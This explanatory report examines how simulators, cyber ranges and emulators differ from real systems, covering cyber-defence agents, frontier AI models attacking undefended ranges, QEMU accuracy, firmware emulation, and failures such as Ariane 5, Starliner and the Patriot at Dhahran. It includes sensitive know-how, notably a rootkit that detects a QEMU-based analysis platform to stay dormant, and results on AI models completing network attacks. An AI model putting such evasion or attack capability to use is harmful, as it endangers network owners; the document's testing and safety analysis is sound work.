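Cyber-defence agents decide which machines to watch, isolate or restart during an attack. Most learn through reinforcement, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and gradually favours the actions that score well. They may need millions of attempts, far too many for a real network, so researchers usually train them in a simulator, where a break-in only changes a few values in memory.

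*FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) reports that network simulators leave out delays while a machine checks a login, actions that only partly succeed, services that depend on each other, and the habits of ordinary users. An administrator's routine health check, for example, can look exactly like an attacker scanning for open ports. Agents trained in CybORG, a widely used simulator, succeeded only 66% of the time on the matching emulated network, according to the original CybORG report, cited in *FOE-Dreamer*.

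The Swedish experiment measured how much ordinary users matter. Nyberg and colleagues trained two agents in a simulator, one of them with artificial false alerts added at a rate of 1%. They then ran both on the range, in two-hour attacks, along with a simple rule that acted on every alert and a defender that did nothing. The defenders could shut a machine down or block its traffic to other subnets. They paid a cost for every machine the attacker controlled and for every machine they had made unavailable. Against an attacker that took the fastest route to the payroll machine, the average costs were as follows (lower is better):

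| Defender | Without scripted users | With scripted users |
|---|---|---|
| Did nothing | 2,904 | 2,883 |
| Simple rule | 4,721 | 9,525 |
| Agent trained without false alerts | 6,307 | 13,205 |
| Agent trained with false alerts | 3,214 | 5,812 |
| People | not tested | 2,956 |

The users made no attacks, but their activity roughly doubled the rate of false alerts, from 1.7% to 3.3%, and the agents responded by shutting off healthy machines. In this scenario, doing nothing led to a lower penalty than any automated defence. Against an attacker that roamed more widely, the agent trained with false alerts did better than inaction, with a penalty of 8,597 compared with 10,875, but people averaged 2,875. Only five people took part, so their averages are rough.

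A simulator without ordinary users would have hidden most of this disruption. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) warns that an agent trained in such a simulator may learn a defence that works but severely disrupts normal traffic. The Swedish figures compare two conditions on the range, but they do not show how well the simulator predicted the results of either. *The MAL Simulator* (2026), which describes the simulator used for the training, leaves a full comparison with the emulated network to later work and notes that such comparisons have little precedent.

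Saika and colleagues moved attack agents from one simulator to another, translating the observations and actions between them. One agent won 99.1% of its attacks in the simulator where it had trained and 47.4% in the other. A second agent, trained to ignore differences between the two simulators, won 60.5% in the first and 45.2% in the second. Someone comparing the agents only in the first simulator would have seen a gap of almost 39 points, but the gap in the second was about 2. Neither simulator was a real network, so the result shows only how strongly a score can depend on one simulator's design.

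Agents trained in simulation can sometimes work outside it. In *NASimEmu* (2023), one such attack agent worked its way through an emulated network of ten virtual hosts, although unreliable connections made some of its actions fail, which had not happened in training. The agent recovered because a failed action left its observations unchanged, and with the same observations it usually chose the same action again. Retrying helps when a connection fails briefly, but an agent facing a permanently closed port would keep retrying without success.

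Du and Kiekintveld trained their defender on an emulated network of eight machines, with real software and scripted users, so they did not have to transfer it from a simulator. To save time, the agent learned a model of the network and practised mostly inside that model. After three days of training, its losses were about half those of two standard methods given the same computing resources. The defender faced only two scripted attackers, neither of which adapted to it, so it remains untested against an attacker that changes tactics.

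### Frontier models on undefended ranges

Companies and governments also use cyber ranges to test how well commercial, general-purpose AI models can attack a network, though these are not tests of military systems. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a specialised model called alias1 each succeeded in half of the benchmark's range exercises. Scores rose quickly after that.

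One of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four subnets. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the range's 32-step attack. In May 2026, AISI reported that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. In later tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed "The Last Ones", according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

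These ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model is not penalized for setting off alerts. It can scan every machine and try thousands of passwords, which might get it shut out of a guarded network within minutes. AISI therefore concluded from its April tests that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Leaving out defenders and their tools makes attackers look stronger, just as leaving out ordinary users makes automated defenders look better.

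Adding defenders to a range raises the same problem, because somebody has to decide how alert and skilled they are. A copy of a working system avoids some of those choices. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to search for security mistakes in a staging version of its research platform, a separate copy for trying out changes. This was defensive work, and the teams found and fixed several real problems. A copy like this can contain mistakes its owners don't know about, which nobody could deliberately build into a range.

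## How emulators imitate hardware, and what they leave out

Each type of processor has an instruction set, the list of basic operations it can carry out. The virtual machines on a cyber range use the same instruction set as the servers they run on, but the processors on the reconnaissance drone's boards use a different one, so a server can run the deployed build only through an emulator.

### One instruction, step by step

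A compiled program is a long series of numbers, each encoding one instruction. *Automatically Locating ARM Instructions Deviation between Real Devices and CPU Emulators* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from ARM, the processor family found in most phones and many drones. The example is a 32-bit instruction that copies a value into memory from a register, one of the processor's few built-in storage slots. The first 12 bits identify the operation. The next four specify the register that holds the memory address, and the four after that specify the register that holds the value. The last eight give an offset from the address.

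An emulator keeps the imitated registers and memory as ordinary data on the host computer. For this instruction, it looks up the address, applies the offset and writes the value to the matching place in the imitated memory, then moves on to the next instruction. It has imitated the instruction correctly if every register and memory cell now holds what it would hold on the real chip.

QEMU is a free emulator on which many others build. According to its *Translator Internals*, QEMU converts a piece of code into the host's own instructions when it first encounters it. It saves time by keeping the translation, so a loop that runs a million times needs translating only once. Some addresses lead to a device instead of memory. On the real board, writing to one might start a motor, and reading another might fetch a byte from the camera. When a program uses such an address, QEMU calls a routine that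 somebody has written to imitate the device.

This procedure does not reproduce timing. QEMU's *TCG Instruction Counting* explains that the emulator can count the instructions it executes but does not imitate how long each would take on real hardware. The count helps make runs repeatable, but it treats quick and slow instructions the same. On a real chip, fetching a value might take 2 nanoseconds from the cache, a small fast memory beside the processor, and 100 nanoseconds from main memory. A million fetches would take 2 milliseconds in the first case and 100 milliseconds in the second, with identical results.

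Some emulators reproduce timing. AdaCore, which sells tools for aviation software, describes them as extremely costly and often very slow. It says fast emulators, including its own QEMU-based product, cannot be used for every type of test.

### Correct answers that arrive too late

The drone's camera delivers 30 frames a second. On the test computer, the recogniser takes 25 milliseconds per frame, or 750 milliseconds of work each second, so it keeps up. On the target processor, it takes 40 milliseconds per frame when the chip is hot, so it finishes only 25 of the 30 frames each second and the other five wait in a queue.

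After 10 seconds, 50 frames are waiting. At 40 milliseconds each, they take 2 seconds to clear, so the autopilot acts on a new picture 2 seconds after the camera takes it. By then, a vehicle moving at 20 metres per second has travelled 40 metres. After a minute, the delay is 12 seconds and the error is 240 metres, unless the drone runs out of memory first.

The drone still passes an accuracy test because every box is in the right place on its own picture. Engineers who know about the queue can easily fix the problem by having the software discard old frames and always take the newest. The software then loses one frame in six, but no picture is more than about 73 milliseconds old when the neural network finishes processing it. The vehicle moves about 1.5 metres in that time. On the test computer, the queue is always empty, so nobody has a reason to look at it.

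Irregular timing can also cause problems even when the average speed is adequate. Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot arm that passes many simulated tests, then touches a real object unsafely. A perfectly regular simulated clock is one of the things that could have hidden the failure.

Programs that share a chip can slow each other down. If the recogniser moves 240 megabytes per frame over a memory connection that carries 12 gigabytes a second, the transfer takes 20 milliseconds. When the drone starts compressing video for its operator, the compression may take half the connection, and the same transfer then takes 40 milliseconds. Each program would pass if tested alone. *A Formal Approach to System Integration Testing* (Elshuber, 2014) points out that conflicts over memory can make correctly written software fail on its target hardware.

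*AMC20 193* (2022), European aviation guidance on multicore processors, uses the term "interference channel" for a property of the platform that can let programs disturb each other in this way. It also defines an intended final configuration, in which engineers have divided up the processor's resources and installed every program on it. Testing the recogniser alone does not reproduce that configuration, even on the right chip. An emulator such as QEMU differs from it further, because the host's memory determines the timing. QEMU's instruction-counting mode also does not work when it runs several emulated cores in parallel.

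Heat makes the same fault harder to catch, because chips slow down when they get too hot. If the drone's processor needs 30 milliseconds per frame when cool, it can handle 33 frames a second, and a five-minute test on an air-conditioned bench will pass. Inside a sealed airframe on a summer afternoon, the chip warms up and slows to 40 milliseconds per frame, and the queue begins to grow. An emulated processor does not heat up. It also has no battery, so it keeps running through a steep climb in which a real drone's motors might draw enough current to lower the supply voltage and restart a board. Testers can see both faults with the real board on a bench if they give it realistic power and airflow and run it long enough.

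### Interrupts, devices and flipped bits

An interrupt is a signal that makes the processor break off its current task and run a short routine, for example to store a radio message that has just arrived. Suppose the autopilot reads the length of the latest message and, 20 nanoseconds later, its contents. If an interrupt stores a new, shorter message between the two reads, the autopilot applies the old length to the new message and treats leftover bytes as part of a command. With 500 checks a second and 20 messages arriving at random moments each second, this happens on average

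500 × 20 × 0.00000002 = 0.0002 times a second,

or once every 83 minutes. About three in ten half-hour flights would encounter it.

Many emulators would never produce this collision. *SoK* (Li, Wang and Zhou, 2026), a survey of tools for running device firmware in emulators, found that most trigger interrupts by a simple rule, such as one interrupt after every 1,000 basic blocks (runs of instructions with no jump in them). These interrupts always fall between blocks, so if both reads are in the same block, the collision cannot occur however long the emulator runs.

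The same tools also produce interrupts that a real chip would hold back. In one firmware image, Li and colleagues traced every crash to an interrupt routine that ran too early and used an address the program had not yet set.

Attached devices are harder to imitate than processors because there are so many kinds and they act on their own. Wang, Hofhammer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reactive Peripheral Modeling for Faithful Firmware Rehosting* that most emulators treat a device as a passive source of values for the program to read. A real Bluetooth radio receives a packet, copies it into memory, sets a flag and raises an interrupt, and the program relies on all of these being consistent. If the emulator raises the interrupt without delivering the packet, the program reads stale data and gets no further. Bluetooth software running on earlier emulators rarely got past searching for other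 devices, so the code for a live connection went almost untested.

If the drone's emulated camera always delivers whole frames, tests cannot show what the driver does with half a frame after vibration loosens a connector. The recogniser may also run on a separate neural-network chip that a general-purpose emulator does not imitate, so testers need another model for that chip or the chip itself. Tests of the Ariane 5 rocket and Boeing's Starliner capsule also missed faults partly because they used stand-ins for attached units.

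Radiation or a worn memory cell can occasionally flip a single bit in the hardware, and the effect depends on which bit. In the usual 32-bit format for fractions, flipping the last bit of 0.5 changes it to 0.50000006, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes it to about 170 trillion trillion trillion. If a number that large ends up in the trained network, the recogniser may misread every frame until somebody reloads the model file.

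Emulated memory doesn't decay, but testers can flip bits in it deliberately. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) describes a QEMU extension that does this to an emulated processor with CHERI, a security design that attaches limits to each memory address a program uses. The paper's main stated limitation is that the emulator doesn't model how faults enter a real chip. The emulator also leaves out error-correcting memory, which would silently repair some of the flips. Such a test can show how the software responds to a particular flip, but not how often that flip will happen in service.

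### Emulator and chip compared

Jiang and colleagues measured how often QEMU gets the result of an instruction wrong. They generated 2,774,649 test instructions, which covered all 1,070 instructions in ARM's specification. For each test instruction, a small program set the registers to the same starting values, ran the instruction, and recorded the registers, the relevant memory and any error signal. They ran these programs on QEMU 5.1.0 and on four boards with successive generations of ARM processor, then compared the records. In this method, called differential testing, any disagreement between two versions counts as a possible fault.

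The emulator and the boards disagreed on 155,642 test instructions, or 5.6%, and these involved almost half of ARM's instructions. The 5.6% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary software would go wrong, because in 88.6% of the disagreements ARM's manual lets chip designers and emulator writers choose the behaviour, and a well-behaved compiler avoids such cases. The rate was 1.5% on the newest of the four boards, the only one running 64-bit instructions.

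Four bugs in QEMU accounted for only 586 of the disagreements. One was in its handling of the instruction that copies a register into memory. One form of that instruction is illegal when the four bits for the address register are all ones, and the real processor rejects it. QEMU did not check for this, so it tried to carry out the copy and then reported a memory error. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

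In 42.1% of the disagreements, the chip raised an error while QEMU carried on normally, and the reverse happened in 4.6%. Such differences can hide a crash or help an attacker. Jiang and colleagues added an instruction that the two handle differently to a rootkit, a type of malware that hides deep in an operating system. On a real device, the error signal triggered the malicious code. On an analysis platform based on QEMU, the instruction produced a different signal and the program quit harmlessly. Someone who checked software for the drone's ground station only in an emulator could therefore approve a program that attacks once it is installed.

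The experiment tested instructions one at a time and ignored speed and attached devices, so it shows only that a mature emulator gets most of a processor's basic operations right. It also took the chip as the standard, which is sensible because real chips have bugs. *Emulation-Completeness of Programming Languages* (2026) argues that a faithful emulator has to reproduce a hardware bug whenever a program could observe it. An emulator written from the manual imitates the chip as its designers intended it to work. *InSPECtor* (2026) likewise uses real hardware to check the machine-readable processor descriptions that some emulators rely on.

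### Running firmware without its device

Emulators handle whole programs much worse than single instructions when their builders know little about the device. Li and colleagues collected 4,571 firmware images for ARM Cortex-M chips, the small processors inside many household and industrial devices. They tried to fuzz each image, feeding it huge numbers of partly random inputs to see whether it crashed. Of the 24 tools they surveyed, they ran those that needed no extra information about the device. At least one tool could fuzz 1,580 of the images, or 34.5%. Even then, an hour of fuzzing reached only about a tenth of the code on average.

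More than a third of the images that ran also crashed. The researchers drew 100 crashes at random from the runs that had got reasonably far, and an automatic diagnosis tool produced results for 98. They traced those 98 by hand and found that all were false alarms caused by wrong interrupts or wrong device behaviour.

One emulator crashed on a drone firmware image because its processor model was incomplete. The drone's flight-control code uses fractions, and the emulator failed at the first instruction for handling them. Another image waited 1.5 seconds at start-up by counting in a loop. Two of the tools misclassified this wait as a hang and stopped before running the rest of the program.

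*FlexEmu* (2025) reports a far better result, with 42 of 44 firmware samples working properly, but it started with more information. It builds its imitation devices from the published source code of their drivers, while Li and colleagues had only the compiled firmware and had to guess even where in memory it belonged. Many of FlexEmu's samples were also simple command-line programs. However, its test of success was stricter than usual, because the firmware had to do its job, such as exchanging network messages. Many earlier tools counted a run as successful if the firmware did not crash or hang, a practice that *What Your Firmware Tells You Is Not How You Should Emulate It* (2022) criticized.

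None of these studies involved a military AI system. The maker of the drone would have the source code, memory layout and device manuals, so its case is closer to FlexEmu's. An armed force that buys a sealed camera module with no documentation is in much the same position as Li and colleagues.

### What aviation guidance accepts

RTCA's *DO-178C*, the main guidance on civil aircraft software, recommends testing on the target computer in surroundings that behave much like the real ones. It also allows makers to earn certification credit for tests on an emulator of that computer, or on a simulator that runs on an ordinary computer. But they should still run selected tests on the complete target computer, "since some errors are only detected in this environment". They also have to list and justify any differences between the code they test and the code that will fly.

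According to DO-178C, tests on the target hardware typically reveal mishandled interrupts, missed time limits, competition for the data bus, and wrong responses to hardware faults or power disturbances. Under the standard, reviewers also examine the source code for such things as conflicts between tasks and the longest time a routine could take, and they must consider how the compiler and hardware might lengthen that time.

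Later work still gives real hardware a role in testing. *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process Based on DO-178C/DO-331* (2020) notes that simulation alone cannot satisfy certain objectives for compiled code. DO-333, a supplement on mathematical proofs of software, states that tests on target hardware are "always required", as quoted in *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (2021), so even a proof does not replace them.

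How far emulators can replace the target computer in testing is still disputed. The British defence company QinetiQ objected to a draft memorandum on the subject from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator. One part of the draft ruled out using simulation to show that software is compatible with its target computer. Another part let the maker analyse the differences between the simulated and target environments and explain why they were acceptable. QinetiQ asked which applied. Such an analysis can cover only the differences somebody has noticed, which is a good reason to keep the selected tests on the target as well.

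### Faults that emulators find and flights miss

Engineers can use an emulator before the drone's circuit board exists. *FMI Meets SystemC* (2025) proposes writing the tests on a virtual version of the hardware, then swapping one adapter to run the same tests on the real board. If engineers find a design error before the board is built, they can fix it by editing a file instead of making a new batch of boards. Airbus has used virtual hardware to test certified aircraft software. *Airborne software tests on a fully virtual platform* (Randimbivololona, Brahmi and Le Meur, 2012) describes the early use of this method at Airbus as an alternative to dedicated test hardware, which engineers often have to put into a particular state before a test can begin.

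An emulator also shows much more of what the software is doing. Jiang and colleagues mention a development board that can hold only 64 kilobytes of trace, the record of executed instructions, whereas an emulator can trace an entire program. The fuller record matters most for errors with delayed effects. Small processors often lack the protection that stops a desktop program when it writes to the wrong part of memory, so the drone might corrupt a stored waypoint in the first minute of a flight and turn the wrong way in the twentieth, with only the turn appearing in the flight log. An emulator can stop at the faulty write if its map of permitted memory is accurate enough.

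An emulator that can pause after any instruction also lets a tester make the two message reads collide on the first attempt, by placing an interrupt between them. In a field trial, the team would have to wait for the collision to happen by chance, and would probably mistake it for a radio fault.

With one line of code on an emulator, testers can create faults that would be too dangerous to create in the air, such as an altimeter that reads 500 metres while the drone is flying just above people's heads.

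A normal flight also seldom includes hostile input. Wang and colleagues built an emulator in which the radio, timers and memory transfers follow rules taken from the hardware manuals. Across 18 Bluetooth programs, it reached on average more than 2.6 times as much code as the best earlier tools and exposed five previously unknown vulnerabilities. All five appear only after two devices have connected. An attacker within radio range could trigger them with malformed packets, but a trial in which friendly equipment sends correct packets would miss them.

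Testers can also compensate for an emulator's lack of realism by running many copies at once. A software fault that occurs once in 1,000 hours on average has about a 1% chance of appearing in twenty half-hour flights, which total ten hours. If 2,000 copies of an emulator run overnight for ten hours at normal speed, they give 20,000 hours of testing, in which the fault should appear about 20 times. The copies need varied inputs, because identical runs would produce identical results. No number of copies will reveal a fault that occurs only when the chip is hot.

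## Failures in which a stand-in or a short test hid the fault

Investigators have published detailed accounts of three systems that passed their tests and then failed in use: the Ariane 5 rocket on its first flight in 1996, Boeing's Starliner capsule on its first orbital flight in 2019, and a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in 1991. None of them used machine learning, and only the Patriot was a weapon.

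### Ariane 5, flight 501

On 4 June 1996, about 37 seconds after its main engine ignited, the first Ariane 5 swerved, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of an independent inquiry board, traced the loss to the inertial reference unit, a box of gyroscopes and accelerometers whose own computer works out the rocket's orientation and speed. The rocket carried two of these units with identical software, so that the main flight computer could switch to the spare if the active one failed.

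Engineers had taken the unit's software almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine aligned the gyroscopes while the rocket stood on the pad, but it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, this let launch teams restart the countdown quickly if it stopped in its last few seconds, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share the same software.

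The routine calculated a number related to horizontal speed and converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. Suppose, for example, that the number peaked at 10,000 on an Ariane 4 flight and grew in proportion to speed. It would then have reached 50,000 on Ariane 5. When the number passed the limit, the conversion failed and the spare unit's processor shut down, as the specification required after any software error. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later and sent out diagnostic data, which the flight computer treated as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the force of the air broke the rocket apart. The alignment routine would have stopped by itself about ten seconds later.

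Two sets of tests could have caught the error. The supplier tested real inertial units under harsher physical conditions than Ariane 5 would impose, but never fed one the accelerations of an Ariane 5 flight, because the project partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the unit's specification. At another site, engineers ran many closed-loop simulations of complete Ariane 5 flights, in which the flight computer's commands affected the next sensor readings. Much of the equipment there was real, but software modules simulated both inertial units. The overflow would occur only when a real unit processed the new trajectory, and no test combined the two. Engineers did connect a real unit to the flight computer in a few other tests, but the board understood that these checked only the wiring and basic communication.

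The project had originally planned to include the real units in the closed-loop simulations. A test bench cannot reproduce the accelerations of a launch, so engineers would have fed artificial sensor signals into each unit through a special connector. The unit's software would still have run exactly as in flight. In 1992, the project dropped the plan for four reasons:

- The units would already have passed their own qualification tests.
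- The electronics that generated the artificial signals were too imprecise for checking the accuracy of navigation.
- Engineers could make a model fail in a chosen way, but not a real unit.
- The unit worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6, which complicated the connection and might reduce precision further.

The board considered these arguments technically valid but still thought the decision risky. It held that a system test also has to show that the parts work together in the particular application, and that a less precise simulation that included the real unit would have been better. Engineers could have checked navigation accuracy separately, by analysis. The appeal to earlier qualification was the weakest of the four reasons, because those tests had left out the trajectory. The software modules may well have given more precise readings than a real unit fed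 with artificial signals, but they only produced the unit's expected output and did not run the code that failed.

After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software on a computer with the recorded trajectory of flight 501, and the software failed in the same way. Simulation could therefore show the fault if it ran the real software. The board recommended building a test facility with as much real equipment as technically feasible, running complete closed-loop simulations before every mission, and including trajectory data in specifications and test requirements.

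The board also wanted reviewers to identify the assumptions in code about the values it receives. Engineers had examined this conversion during development. They found seven variables that could cause such an error but protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They believed that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data.

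### Starliner's missing thruster map

Boeing built Starliner to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. It first flew to orbit in December 2019, without a crew. Testing had missed two software errors, only one of which involved an emulator.

The capsule has a crew module, which returns to Earth, and a service module, which burns up in the atmosphere. After they separate, a propulsion controller fires the service module's thrusters to keep it clear of the crew module. The software needs a "jet map", a table of thrusters and valves, and a different one once the service module is flying alone. Boeing had included only the map for the joined spacecraft. According to Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*, the service module could have rammed the crew module and damaged its heat shield.

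John Mulholland, Boeing's manager for Starliner, said the real controller was in New Mexico for thruster test firings when Boeing ran the qualification test of that part of the software. Engineers used an emulator instead, and it did not have the correct map either, so the test missed the fault. By the time of the flight, the controller was back in the laboratory. After the other software error showed up in orbit and prompted a wider review, engineers reran the separation sequence with the real controller and found the fault. They sent a correction to the capsule about three hours before it landed.

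Boeing had taken the controller's design from another programme. According to SpaceNews, Mulholland said the need for a second map was never included in the controller's interface control documents, which record what connected parts should send to and receive from each other. Neither news report states what the emulator's builders worked from. If they used the same documents, they had no way to know that a second map existed.

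This account comes from Boeing, which was also keen to deny that its engineers had taken shortcuts, but NASA supports part of it. A joint NASA and Boeing review team identified 61 corrective and preventive actions for the two software errors, including making emulators similar enough to the real flight system to expose faults. Boeing promised to define exactly which hardware must be in the laboratory before each test. NASA classified the flight's problems as a high-visibility close call, a label it had used about 24 times since 2004.

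The other error put Starliner's mission clock 11 hours out, because the capsule copied the time from its Atlas 5 launch rocket before the rocket had set the correct time for the final countdown. After the capsule separated, its software treated an essential engine firing as long past and skipped it. Controllers on the ground had to command the firing themselves, after trouble with the radio link. By then the capsule had used so much fuel that it could not reach the station.

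Boeing and the rocket's operator, United Launch Alliance, had tested the launch together but ended the simulation when the capsule separated. The engine firing was due about half an hour after lift-off, and Mulholland said a run only minutes longer would have revealed the problem. A full run from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours, so Boeing had tested the mission in sections. It promised to run the whole sequence before future flights. However, engineers would not have found the missing map in a longer run if they had kept using the same emulator.

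### When the stand-in shares the software's mistake

A test with a stand-in reveals a fault only if the software is inconsistent with the stand-in. If engineers build both on the same mistaken assumption, the two are consistent and the test passes.

For example, the reconnaissance drone's interface document might give the altimeter's units as feet when the real altimeter reports metres. Two programmers work from this document, one writing the autopilot and the other a simulated altimeter. The operator orders the drone to fly at 120 metres, which the autopilot converts to 394 feet. In simulation, the drone climbs to 120 metres, the altimeter reports 394, and the autopilot levels off. On the real drone, the altimeter reports 120 at that height. The autopilot treats this as 120 feet and keeps climbing until the altimeter reports 394, at a height of 394 metres.

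Repeating the simulation 10,000 times would give the same pass each time. More careful programming would not help, because the error is in the document, which both programmers followed correctly. Having two programmers does protect against misreading. If each independently has a 1 in 100 chance of misreading a line, both will misread it in only 1 case in 10,000, and their programs may still disagree because they made different mistakes. But if the line has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, both programs will share the error in 1 case in 100. Connecting the real altimeter would expose the error on the first run, since its readings do not depend on the document.

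Omissions are harder to find than false statements. A reviewer can check "feet" against the altimeter's manual, but has nothing to check when a jet map or trajectory is missing. The Ariane 5 partners agreed to leave the trajectory out of the specification, and Lions noted that the volume of documents hid the reasoning about the unprotected variables from outside reviewers.

Backup equipment can also share a fault with the equipment it backs up. Ariane 5's spare inertial unit would have helped if a component had broken in the active one, but it ran identical software and failed on the same calculation. The inquiry board blamed the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. It recommended treating software as faulty until the best current methods show that it is correct.

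### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

Even a test with no stand-ins can miss a fault that takes many hours to develop. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base never engaged the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer calculated time.

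When the radar detects a possible missile, the computer predicts where it will be next and looks only in that area, called the range gate. Finding the object there confirms that it is a Scud. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and on the time of the last detection. The computer counted time in tenths of a second from the moment it was switched on, then converted the count to seconds with a precision of only 24 bits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the result was slightly too small. GAO's figures imply an error of about 0.000000095 seconds for each tenth of a second counted. In 100 hours there are 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the error grew to

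3,600,000 × 0.000000095 = 0.34 seconds.

The range gate moved further from its target the longer the battery ran:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Officials at the Army's Patriot Project Office said the system would fail to track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. The distances in the table imply a target speed of about 2,000 metres per second, somewhat faster than the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives for a Scud. At either speed, the shift grows steadily with running time.

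The Army designed the Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and expected a battery to operate for only a few hours in one place before moving. GAO does not describe the tests before the war, but its figures show that a realistic test of that mission would have revealed little. After four hours, the clock error is 0.014 seconds, during which an aircraft at top speed travels about 9 metres. Testers could have used a real radar, computer and aircraft without noticing anything wrong. In Saudi Arabia, the batteries stayed in fixed positions and faced missiles two and a half times as fast.

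Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, set the clock back to zero, so many short tests cannot replace a long one. Running thousands of emulator copies overnight would also miss the fault, because after ten hours the range gate has shifted by only about 25% and every copy still tracks its target. Restoring a saved snapshot before every run can hide this kind of fault in the same way.

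The Army had two weeks' warning. US commanders had decided not to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and on 11 February their data showed that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. At that rate, the shift would reach 50% after 20 hours, but Army officials did not calculate this limit from the data. They assumed that other crews ran their systems for less than eight hours at a time. They still corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. Five days later, they warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long was too long.

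The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, crews could have avoided the fault by restarting the system every few hours. GAO made no formal recommendations, but it reported a later endurance test to check that running the system for long periods caused no other problems.

### Late discoveries on the F-35

The F-35 fighter is a more recent military case. Official reports blame laboratories for the late discovery of some of its faults, but none attributes those faults to machine learning. The public reports mostly give totals and general causes, so they don't show which difference between laboratory and aircraft hid a particular fault.

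GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*, published in March 2021, cited a consulting firm's count of software defects between December 2017 and September 2020. Of these, 656, or 23%, were found only after the software had gone to test aircraft. The programme office said that the contractor, Lockheed Martin, should ideally find defects in the laboratory, or at least before the software reaches the test aircraft. Pilots later found 386 defects in software that the programme had released to operational aircraft.

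A fault found late may be one that the laboratory could have revealed if someone had repeated the right tests there. GAO also described features that arrived late in development and a schedule that left too little time for regression testing, which means repeating old tests after a change to check that everything still works. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, from the Pentagon's operational test office, pointed to the same weakness in fiscal year 2025. Operational testers wrote 17 deficiency reports about one software version, many of them on functions that had worked in earlier versions.

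In its report for fiscal year 2020, DOT&E attributed the high rate at which faults were discovered in operational testing and in the field to poor initial software quality and limited laboratory and flight-test capacity. It also criticised the laboratory that prepares the data files the F-35 uses to identify radar signals. Some of its equipment could not pass simulated signals to the aircraft's sensors as they would arrive in the open air. Each test line had eight high-fidelity signal channels, although the programme's own analysis had recommended 16 to 20. The laboratory therefore could not fully reproduce the dense mixture of signals an F-35 would meet in combat against a well-equipped opponent.

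Lieutenant General Michael Schmidt, who headed the programme, described its software laboratory as "not fully representative of the flight test environment", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He added that it had far too little capacity and that staff had to keep switching it between software versions. In *Statement of Lieutenant General Michael Schmidt* (2024), he told Congress that an independent review team had linked the late discovery of defects to inadequate digital infrastructure across the industry's laboratories.

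The F-35's upgrade programme had expected simulation to replace some of its flight tests. But DOT&E found that the development process had added no significant simulation facilities, and that flight testing had become a cycle of "fly-fix-fly". Developers planned three iterations of the software version with the 17 deficiency reports, but needed at least 13. In February 2024, operational testers ordered a halt to their tests of it because of critical deficiencies and poor stability. More than 45 months after its first test flight, it had still not reached the field.

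## What changes when a model is compiled for its final hardware

The Ariane 5, Starliner and Patriot systems ran rules that programmers had written. A neural network goes through more steps before deployment, and each step can change its answers. Engineers usually train a network in a framework such as PyTorch, on large processors with plenty of memory and electrical power. To run it on the reconnaissance drone, they convert it to another file format, merge some of its operations, store its numbers with fewer bits and compile it for one type of chip.

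An accuracy score from the framework therefore describes a different program from the one that runs on the final hardware. Researchers have measured the difference on tablets, single-board computers, satellite processors and data-centre servers. None of this work involved a military AI system.

### Conversion and fused operations

A trained network consists of operations and weights, the numbers those operations use. *Hardware optimization on Android for inference of AI models* (Gherasim and García Sánchez, 2025) describes moving several image-recognition networks from PyTorch to an Android tablet. PyTorch wrote each network out in an exchange format called ONNX, and a second program converted that file to the format the tablet runs. Each piece of software has its own version of every operation, and the versions don't match exactly. The converted networks lost between 0.83 and 1.77 percentage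 points of accuracy before any compression.

*AIPC* (2026) lists common problems in converting models for Qualcomm chips. The chips' software supports only some operations, so engineers often have to replace the others with equivalents. The converter may also change the order in which an image's values are stored in memory. If a drone's camera software still sent them in the old order, the recognition model would receive a scrambled image and draw meaningless boxes. Engineers would notice that on the first run, but a smaller mismatch is easier to miss.

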